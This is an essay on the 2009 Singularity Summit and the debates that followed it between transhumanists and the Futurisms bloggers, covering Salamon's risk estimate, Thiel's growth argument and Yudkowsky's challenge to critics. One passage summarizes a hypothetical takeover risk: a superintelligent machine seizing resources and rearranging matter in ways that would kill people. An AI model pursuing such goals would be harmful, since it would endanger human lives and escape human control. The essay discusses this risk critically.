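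Another reader accused the blogger of thinking like a medieval serf who believes that God sends every misfortune and nothing can prevent it. The reader wrote that a good homeowner takes out insurance, and asked whether the blogger's arguments sounded more like those of people who buy insurance or people who don't.

The insurance analogy suits what Yudkowsky had asked for, since a homeowner pays a modest premium and still has money for football. It works less well on the first objection, because homeowners agree that fire is bad and insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, whereas nobody has such records for extinction. An insurer also couldn't pay anyone after an extinction, so fire prevention would be a closer comparison. Yudkowsky challenged the blog in November 2009.

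### Salamon's calculation

Salamon closed the conference with "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". She said that people act out of habit and culture, and more from roles than from goals, Schulman reported in The New Atlantis (2009). They might spend four years in medical school because they think being a doctor is important, without doing basic research on what different careers pay. She recommended writing down rough estimates and using them to choose.

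Schulman replied, "Apparently roles cannot be goals", and wondered whether Salamon spoke at conferences to maximize her income. He was right that a person can want to be a doctor for its own sake, in which case comparing salaries is irrelevant. It would still make sense for that person to check, as Salamon advised, whether medical school leads to the life they have in mind.

Salamon then applied the method to artificial intelligence, putting the risk at 7 percent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. Schulman guessed that the 7 percent was the chance of the world ending. He had not blogged her opening talk, which would have made the meaning clearer. *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a rough transcript of that talk, argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very powerful machine would rearrange the matter around it to suit its goals. It adds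 that most ways of rearranging people would kill them, even if the machine had no hostility towards humans, and that only careful design of its goals beforehand would make it safe.

A 7 percent chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives. Salamon also estimated the value of work to reduce the risk. Schulman caught only "some dollar amount", but Salamon's figure was roughly 800 lives for every $100 of funding. If every dollar did as much good as the first, about $61 million would remove the entire risk. It is hard to believe the problem was so cheap to solve. A rough calculation can show that a subject deserves attention, but this one depends heavily on how much a donation reduces the risk, which nobody knew how to measure.

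Schulman thought such estimates were always a little absurd and these were especially silly. He asked whether Salamon believed she had invented utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. She concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the Singularity and fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. Schulman called it an underwhelming end to the Summit, while Khan's only comment was "Preach it girl!"

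J. Storrs Hall, a researcher in nanotechnology and AI, liked Salamon's talk much better than Schulman did. In Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, he called it a very nice presentation of a theory about how much time to spend deciding what to think about. He had worked on the same problem in the 1990s, for programs that must divide up their own computing time. His description fits Salamon's title better than Schulman's does. If Hall's reading is right, she could defend a crude estimate as a way to find out whether a more careful one is worth the effort.

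Hall argued that if people make such poor decisions, then Yudkowsky and Salamon had given one of the best arguments for building AI as fast as possible, a conclusion they would not have welcomed. He said a machine with human-level perception and rational decision-making would do better than people, because "It's a low bar". His argument overlooks the main point of Salamon's opening talk, that a machine may reason extremely well in pursuit of a goal that is disastrous for people.

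Hall's one criticism was that Salamon had left out the value of future AIs to themselves. He thought machines as conscious and intelligent as humans would deserve the same moral concern, and superintelligent ones might be more valuable than people. Counting their value could completely change the result of her calculation, and arithmetic cannot decide whether to count it. Although Hall admired the talk, his criticism supports Schulman's claim that these questions involve values.

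### Thiel on a Singularity that comes too slowly

Earlier that afternoon, Thiel had listed some common fears about the Singularity and asked the audience to raise their hands for the ones they shared. Schulman recorded five of them in The New Atlantis, with his estimates of the response:

| Fear | Hands raised |
|---|---|
| Robots kill humans | About 10% |
| Runaway biotechnology | 30% |
| War in the Middle East, made worse by new technology | 20% |
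| A totalitarian state uses technology to oppress people | 15% |
| The Singularity takes too long | 30%, with laughter and applause |

Few people raised their hands for killer robots, even at the Singularity Institute's own conference. The audience laughed at the last fear, but Thiel said it was perhaps the most dangerous possibility of all.

Thiel argued that a loan is a claim on the future, since the borrower promises to pay with money they do not yet have. Most borrowers can repay when the economy grows every year, but when growth falls short, claims exceed the wealth available to meet them and a credit crisis follows. He therefore saw the financial crash of the previous two years as a failure of technology, because society had borrowed against growth that only new technology could deliver. He concluded that global stability depends on a "Good Singularity".

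As evidence of slow progress, Thiel said that American real wages had not risen since 1973 and that people worked longer hours. Khan recalled that Thiel also told listeners to look at 1950s science fiction and notice how little the world had changed. A reader of Schulman's post disputed the figures, arguing that total pay, including benefits such as health care, had risen a great deal and that average hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. If the reader was right, the stagnation was milder than Thiel claimed. His argument about credit could still hold, since it requires only that growth be slower than lenders expected.

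Schulman compared Thiel's argument to telling other poker players that his pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already set aside the winnings for rent. But Thiel was warning of what happens if growth does not come, and the joke would work against someone who claimed that growth must come because people need it.

Schulman stood in line with the audience, blogging with one hand, and asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel said there might be another collapse like the recent one, and that people would have to deal with it then. Schulman tried again, but the audience grew restless and he sat down. He wrote afterwards that he should have asked why speeding up innovation is so crucial if a collapse is coming anyway.

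A reader suggested in answer that a more advanced civilization could deflect a meteor or stop a pandemic. Schulman replied that Thiel had been talking specifically about economic collapse. Thiel could also have said that a later collapse is better than an earlier one, because people would have the benefits of growth in the meantime. That is a reasonable case for innovation, but it is a weaker claim than the one he made on stage. People recover even from painful financial crashes, so a slow Singularity would be an existential risk only if it led to something worse, such as a major war or permanent decline.

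Still, more people lined up to question Thiel than any speaker before him, Kurzweil included.

### Yudkowsky's position since

Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic about AI. In 2025, MIRI announced that he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book meant to warn as many people as possible about superintelligent AI.

He was still defending the position in January 2026 at an event held by the transhumanist organization Humanity Plus, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). The philosopher Max More answered that too much caution does existential harm of its own, an argument close to Thiel's. Sandberg, who had given the talk on brain emulation in 2009, took a position between them. He accepted that the risks are real but thought several imperfect layers of defense might be enough.

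The institute has also moved towards politics and persuasion, which Schulman said such questions require. It announced in early 2024 that it would concentrate on communicating its view of the danger, and its governance team later published a research agenda on AI policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Any government that considers this has to estimate the danger, which the research on biases may help it do. It also has to decide how much its citizens should give up to avoid the danger, and whether to trust its rivals to do the same.

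## The movement's aims and the replies of attendees and organizers

Schulman's closing review focused more on what sort of event the Summit was than on the speakers' arguments. He objected to the academic format because the Singularity, he wrote, "is a movement, one with goals it seeks to accomplish," and not a business, an academic discipline or a science.

In the long passage that Al Fin quoted in *Singularity Summit Postscript*, Schulman explained what had given him this impression. Attendees seemed most excited during the breaks, when they crowded around the best-known speakers. Many were happy just to be among people who shared their views because, some told him, many attendees had known the movement only through the internet. He also heard one person after another complain that they had not been able to ask questions. He concluded that people wanted to discuss what they were all engaged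 in, but that the organizers had given them facts they could have read at home. He suggested running future Summits more like seminars.

The blogger Al Fin agreed about the audience, but wrote that if Singularitarians go to conferences for inspiration, the organizers should learn from political rallies and revival meetings. Schulman thought the Summit was already too much like those events.

### Applause lines

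In his Sunday talk on longevity, Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and novelist, described "Methuselah flies", descended from flies bred for long life. He said they were still having sex long after normal flies had died, and that anyone who found that interesting should pay attention. The audience laughed and applauded. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis (2009) that speakers had been making such remarks all along, and that they were not really jokes but more a "glib affirmation of everyone's aims". The talk felt to him like a pep rally or a political meeting.

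Someone then asked what the US Food and Drug Administration thought of Benford's work, given that it does not count ageing as a disease. Benford let David Rose, an investor, answer. Rose said that everyone in the room was "going to hell in a handbasket" through ageing, whatever genetic diseases they had, and that they were trying to stop this. Some of the audience cheered. Schulman asked, "Who is it that they think they're sticking it to?"

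A reader named Matthew replied that they were sticking it to people who want the status quo, which he said is most of the world. He said most people claim to want to die fairly soon because they expect a long life to be boring and painful. Another reader asked where he was meeting all these people. Rose's case has a simpler answer, since the question was about a regulator and the audience was probably cheering the idea of defying it.

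Schulman also complained that Benford was mostly selling his company's genetic tests and the food supplements matched to them. Khan's summary in *Singularity Summit 2009* is similar, and Notaro (2009), in *Singularity Summit Coverage*, recorded Benford telling a young man in the audience that he would probably live to be 150 or 200. So at least one talk was business, despite the closing review. Salamon ended the conference by asking people to fund the Singularity Institute, and Koski (2009), in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone*, mentions a similar pitch from a "friend" of the institute. These appeals are better evidence of a movement than the applause, because audiences clap at most conferences.

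### Kurzweil and the closing panel

The master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil on Saturday as the reason everyone was there. Schulman reported in The New Atlantis (2009) that a few people tried to start a standing ovation, but it did not catch on. He compared Kurzweil to a king who comes down after the play to deliver his judgement, and thought the audience was rapt without especially wanting to know what the king had to say. On Sunday he wrote that people had come "for the man, not for the ideas".

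Other reports confirm that Kurzweil was the main attraction. Myers described wild applause, and according to Flavorwire's *Man vs. Machine* the audience fell silent in anticipation as he took the stage. Stuart Fox, whose account Ross reprints in abridged form, calls him the man everyone came to see and describes a standing ovation. This appears to contradict Schulman, but Fox and Schulman may have been writing about different talks. Fox gives many figures on the growth of computing power, while Schulman says that Kurzweil brought only a pad of paper on Saturday. Koski remembered more than a hundred slides on the first day, so either Koski or Schulman must be mistaken.

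Schulman was more interested in why people deferred to Kurzweil, but the evidence on this is thinner, because listeners could applaud him without accepting everything in his book. Fox called the listeners "skeptics, crazies, and disciples" and was himself unconvinced that a digital brain would become conscious.

De Grey, Yudkowsky and Thiel were on the closing panel. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, asked when each had realized that he wanted to change the world. Thiel said that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned of the Singularity, it was natural to join in and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that after he saw there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. De Grey had wanted to be a great pianist until he realized that years of practice would only add one more pianist to the many already playing. Later he was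 horrified to discover that nobody was trying to stop ageing.

Vassar also asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. Yudkowsky chose human rationality. Thiel chose competition, which he thought could be extremely good but could also crush people. He was glad that computers had overtaken humans at chess when he was young, because it taught him not to worry so much about being a champion.

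Schulman dismissed the panel in his review as a "behind the scenes" interview about personalities. But his post in The New Atlantis (2009) records an important disagreement about how to treat people who reject the movement's aims. De Grey wanted to embarrass those who defend ageing, so that they would see how wrong they were. Thiel preferred to explain his views patiently, because people have different cultures and values and may have deep reasons for what they believe. Schulman found Thiel the most charming, whereas Khan thought him a little out of place and enjoyed the panel as comedy.

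### What other attendees saw

Aaron Diaz, who draws the web comic *Dresden Codak*, had never been to such a gathering and feared he would find science fiction fans waiting for a "nerd rapture". He wrote that he was instead probably the dumbest person in the room. He had also expected cheerleading, but the speakers ranged from believers in a sudden, inevitable Singularity to an AI researcher who considered that belief a cognitive bias of futurists. Diaz found Yudkowsky clever and funny, whereas Schulman had found Yudkowsky condescending and thought the audience was uneasy with him. About half the people Diaz met read his comic, and he signed autographs in the lobby, which gave him some reason to feel warmly about the weekend.

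John Derbyshire, writing for the conservative magazine National Review, was closer to Schulman in politics and no easier to impress. He called the Summit a "geekfest" and estimated that more than 95 percent of the audience was male. Like Schulman, he praised Chalmers and Thiel, but he called Kurzweil the star performer and found him much more impressive in person than in print. On a scale from 0 (complete disbelief in the Singularity) to 10 (unquestioning faith), Derbyshire put himself at 4 when he arrived and 6 when he left, which suggests that the talks did more than reassure believers.

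Ronald Bailey's article for Reason mentions meeting "a happy band" of technophiles and transhumanists, but is otherwise almost entirely about the speakers' arguments. It gives Kurzweil no more space than several others. Diaz even thought the organizers had pushed other speakers forward instead of making Kurzweil the front man, though the master of ceremonies' introduction seems to contradict this. Kurzweil spoke twice, but so did Nielsen, Benford, Thiel and Salamon.

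Nearly everyone agreed with Schulman about the breaks. Khan went to the Summit mainly to socialize and, judging by the crowd in the coffee room, so did many others. Diaz could always find a group having an interesting conversation. Not all of these people belonged to a movement. Myers met two hedge fund managers from London who had come because the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments, and Schulman had lunch with a cabin maker who wanted to talk about knots in wood. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis that it was funny "what different types are drawn to the Singularity".

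Some of the speakers did not belong to the movement either. Seeman told Koski that he had barely heard of the Singularity and was not sure why the organizers had invited him. A couple of others publicly doubted Kurzweil's view of accelerating progress. When someone asked Thiel what would happen if only the rich got the new technologies, he said he was more worried that the technologies would not arrive at all. Notaro questioned that answer, despite being sympathetic enough to raise a hand for Thiel's fear of a slow Singularity.

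Schulman was right that the Singularity was not an academic discipline in 2009. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who did not attend, told Myers that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned it. But a movement can use a science, as environmentalists use ecology, and the Summit mixed the two. Its organizers wanted support for their goals, while many of the speakers were scientists describing their ordinary work. This may be why Schulman found the conference both too dry and too much like a rally.

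### The H+ Summit at Harvard

The H+ Summit at Harvard in June 2010 made the Singularity Summit in New York look better by comparison. Most of the several dozen speakers at Harvard had only ten minutes, the schedule ran late, and the organizers skipped every question session. They asked for questions by Twitter, although everyone was in the same room, and answered none of them. Instead, people shouted comments during the talks, especially a man Schulman believed to be one of the organizers. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis (2010) that the Singularity Summit had had longer, more focused lectures and a stronger relationship between speakers and audience, although he had complained about it on all of these points at the time.

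He had the discussion he wanted at a party in a converted garage. He found that people relaxed once he made clear that he was not secretly hoping to pass laws restricting their freedom. He agreed with one guest that permanent drug-induced bliss might not be a good thing, and with the speaker Ramez Naam that Einstein would have had a better life than someone who only eats ice cream, even if he had never shared his work with anyone.

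These conversations led Schulman to his most interesting argument against the movement's aims. The transhumanists he met were enjoying beer, barbecue, gossip and the nervousness of getting to know strangers. Yet they wanted a world of beings with no need to eat, drink or struggle through a conversation, where none of this could happen and the words for it might lose their meaning. He found it hard to believe that people who enjoyed this life so much could want it to end, or that they clearly understood what would replace it. When he asked an organizer at lunch whether he didn't like eating, the man said that he did, but that he preferred learning and could be using the time for that.

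One reader answered that it was presumptuous to expect a complete break. This reader argued that beings that powerful could surely keep eating and conversing if they wanted, and that the change might be too gradual for anyone to notice. Another, named Mark, said that such paradoxes are common, citing libertarians who have benefited from the state but hold conferences about abolishing it. Someone, presumably Schulman, replied that this is a good reason to question the libertarians too. A third reader objected that by this standard anyone with radical ideas would be a hypocrite for living in the world as it is.

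The organizer had only said which of two pleasures he preferred, which isn't hypocrisy. A child can enjoy childhood and still want to grow up. But unlike a child, who can see what adults are like, people who want to become posthuman have never met one. Schulman's doubt about whether people understand what they are choosing is therefore still reasonable, at least for the most radical changes. It applies much less to someone who wants another fifty healthy years of familiar pleasures like beer and barbecue.

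Schulman also questioned how the movement saw itself politically. Bailey, who spoke at Harvard, compared future laws against enhanced people to past laws against racial minorities. In The New Atlantis (2010), Schulman pointed out that transhumanists were mostly white men and among the least oppressed people in the world. A reader asked why that should weaken the analogy, and Schulman conceded that the argument was not decisive. Bailey himself had noted a more practical difficulty in building a coalition for the enhanced, since no enhanced people existed yet.

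### The Rapture

In a comment on Schulman's review of the first day, a reader named Alan wrote that people talked about the Singularity just as some Christians talk about the Rapture, when they expect God to take believers up to heaven. The blog's reply in The New Atlantis said he was "quite right" and credited the novelist Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the Rapture for nerds". It added that the two are not exactly alike, because transhumanists want to bring about their Rapture themselves.

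Someone who expects God to act can only wait and prepare, but Yudkowsky and Salamon were asking people to work on a problem that might go badly. Michael Anissimov, who helped organize the Summits, made a similar distinction within his own movement. Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010), which identifies him as the Singularity Institute's media director, describes his impatience with transhumanists who sit back and expect technology to solve everything.

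In November 2009 Anissimov turned the comparison with religion against transhumanism's critics. On his blog, Accelerating Future, he quoted with approval an article claiming that all the prominent opponents of transhumanism were religious. The article named Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Bill McKibben. Anissimov wrote that such critics want immortality as much as he does, but "think they can get it through magic".

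Futurisms answered on 29 November with "Looking for Serious Debate", a post in The New Atlantis. It is unclear whether Keiper or Schulman wrote it. The author complains that Anissimov had credited Rubin with "something that I wrote", which rules out only Rubin. The post argues that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and that Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben rely on reasons anyone can examine. Nobody at Futurisms had said that people should accept suffering because it leads to paradise. The blog objected that transhumanism's promises rested on faith and fantasy, that the result might be nothing like paradise, and that people can use the promise of paradise to excuse things they should not tolerate.

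In the comments, Anissimov admitted that his post was not a refutation and that he had seen nothing religious on the blog. He said his closing remarks were about religious bioethicists in general, although he assumed that the bloggers were religious too. He still maintained that people's religion deeply affects what they consider important, even when they don't mention it. The reply called this evasive.

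Futurisms had the better of this exchange. Anissimov is probably right that religion influences moral judgement, but so does the lack of it, and neither determines whether the arguments are sound. But the blog was not entirely consistent in objecting to Anissimov's talk of magic while accusing transhumanists of faith. Weeks earlier it had endorsed the Rapture comparison, and The New Atlantis' *Gregory Benford on living longer* (2009) shows that Schulman's post on Kurzweil's first talk was titled "He walks among us". The blog could defend its accusation of faith as a complaint about missing evidence, but its jokes invited a reply in kind.

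Nobody in the thread answered when a commenter, apparently Anissimov again, asked whether the bloggers wanted to ban all enhancement or only to regulate it carefully. The commenter said that he favoured some form of regulation himself.

In 2010, Rubin replied in The New Atlantis to Anissimov's claim that Christianity and Islam are at base transhumanist because they promise an escape from death and an upgrade to something like an angel. Rubin argued that Biblical religion is about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects things of people. In his view, transhumanism has no such God and prizes pride, whereas the Bible teaches humility. He compared calling transhumanism a substitute for religion to offering Coke instead of red wine because both are dark and drinkable.

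A commenter named Gubrud disagreed and listed the parallels: evolution as the creation story, superhuman AI as the coming saviour or destroyer, cryonics as the proper way to treat the dead, and believers who gather to tell each other that they believe. Rubin answered that Gubrud could widen the definition, but that a word becomes less useful as it covers more things. Rubin's objection counts against the Rapture joke on his own blog as well as against Anissimov.

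### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky also commented on "Looking for Serious Debate", challenging the blog to name a single bioconservative paper that engaged with advanced transhumanist writing. "Bioconservative" is the transhumanists' name for critics who object on moral grounds to remaking human nature. By "advanced" he meant work on the level of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Max More or himself, and specifically not Kurzweil.

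Futurisms replied that Yudkowsky did not get to decide which transhumanists were serious. It said that Kurzweil sold more books than any of the others, and that his treatment at the Summit showed that "even the cognoscenti" gave him a place of prominence. This point was fair, because Yudkowsky's own institute had put Kurzweil on stage twice. The blog then cited Rubin's essays in the journal, a 2008 book chapter on More, Bostrom and others, and a volume from the President's Council on Bioethics in which Rubin had responded to an essay by Bostrom, who had declined an offer to reply.

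*What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (Rubin, 2008) comes close to the one paper Yudkowsky had asked for. It discusses two of the four writers on Yudkowsky's list, along with David Pearce, who wants to re-engineer brains so that people are happy all the time. But Rubin works mainly from Bostrom's "Transhumanist FAQ" and More's "Principles of Extropy", which he calls "admittedly popular presentations". He defends the choice by arguing that transhumanism is a movement and seeks followers through these documents. A year later, Schulman said much the same about the Summit.

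Rubin still responds to serious arguments in the chapter, including the common transhumanist claim that restraint is pointless because any country that gives up a dangerous technology will be at the mercy of those that don't. He accepts that this argument is powerful, but says it shows only that restraint is difficult. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, but hardly anyone concludes that plans for them should go on the web. He adds that Kurzweil himself joined Bill Joy in opposing the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. This is a good answer to the case against relinquishment that Kurzweil made in New York, and Schulman could have used it.

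Rubin's older work would have met the challenge less well because Yudkowsky had ruled Kurzweil out. Messerly (2016), in *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"*, describes a 2003 essay by Rubin as a systematic attack on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

The next comment reads, "Okay, that 2008 book chapter seems reasonably engaged." It was most likely Yudkowsky's, since he had issued the challenge. Another commenter then quoted Yudkowsky's list of advanced writers, which ended with his own name, and added that it spoke for itself.

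Futurisms met Yudkowsky's challenge as he had worded it. His underlying complaint that critics choose easy targets was reasonable, and so was Schulman's earlier complaint that Kurzweil chose easy targets among the Singularity's critics.

Anissimov later described what he considered a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited Futurisms, especially an essay by Rubin, with prompting him to see it. The blog replied in The New Atlantis, with some condescension, that it was happy to set him on the right path. It also mocked him for finding it "unacceptable" that bullets injure the human body, on the grounds that injuring people is what bullets are for. A reader asked whether, by that reasoning, people should leave diseases uncured.

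Another reader, who had looked up the essay, took it as a warning against transhumanism as a single mass movement and agreed with it, but did not expect such a movement to form. The reader thought people with different values would form their own communities, some transhumanist and some traditional, and the most radical could leave for space. Rubin had anticipated this kind of answer in his 2008 chapter, where he wrote that the transhumanists' belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction", because a world can contain many ways of living, none of them human.
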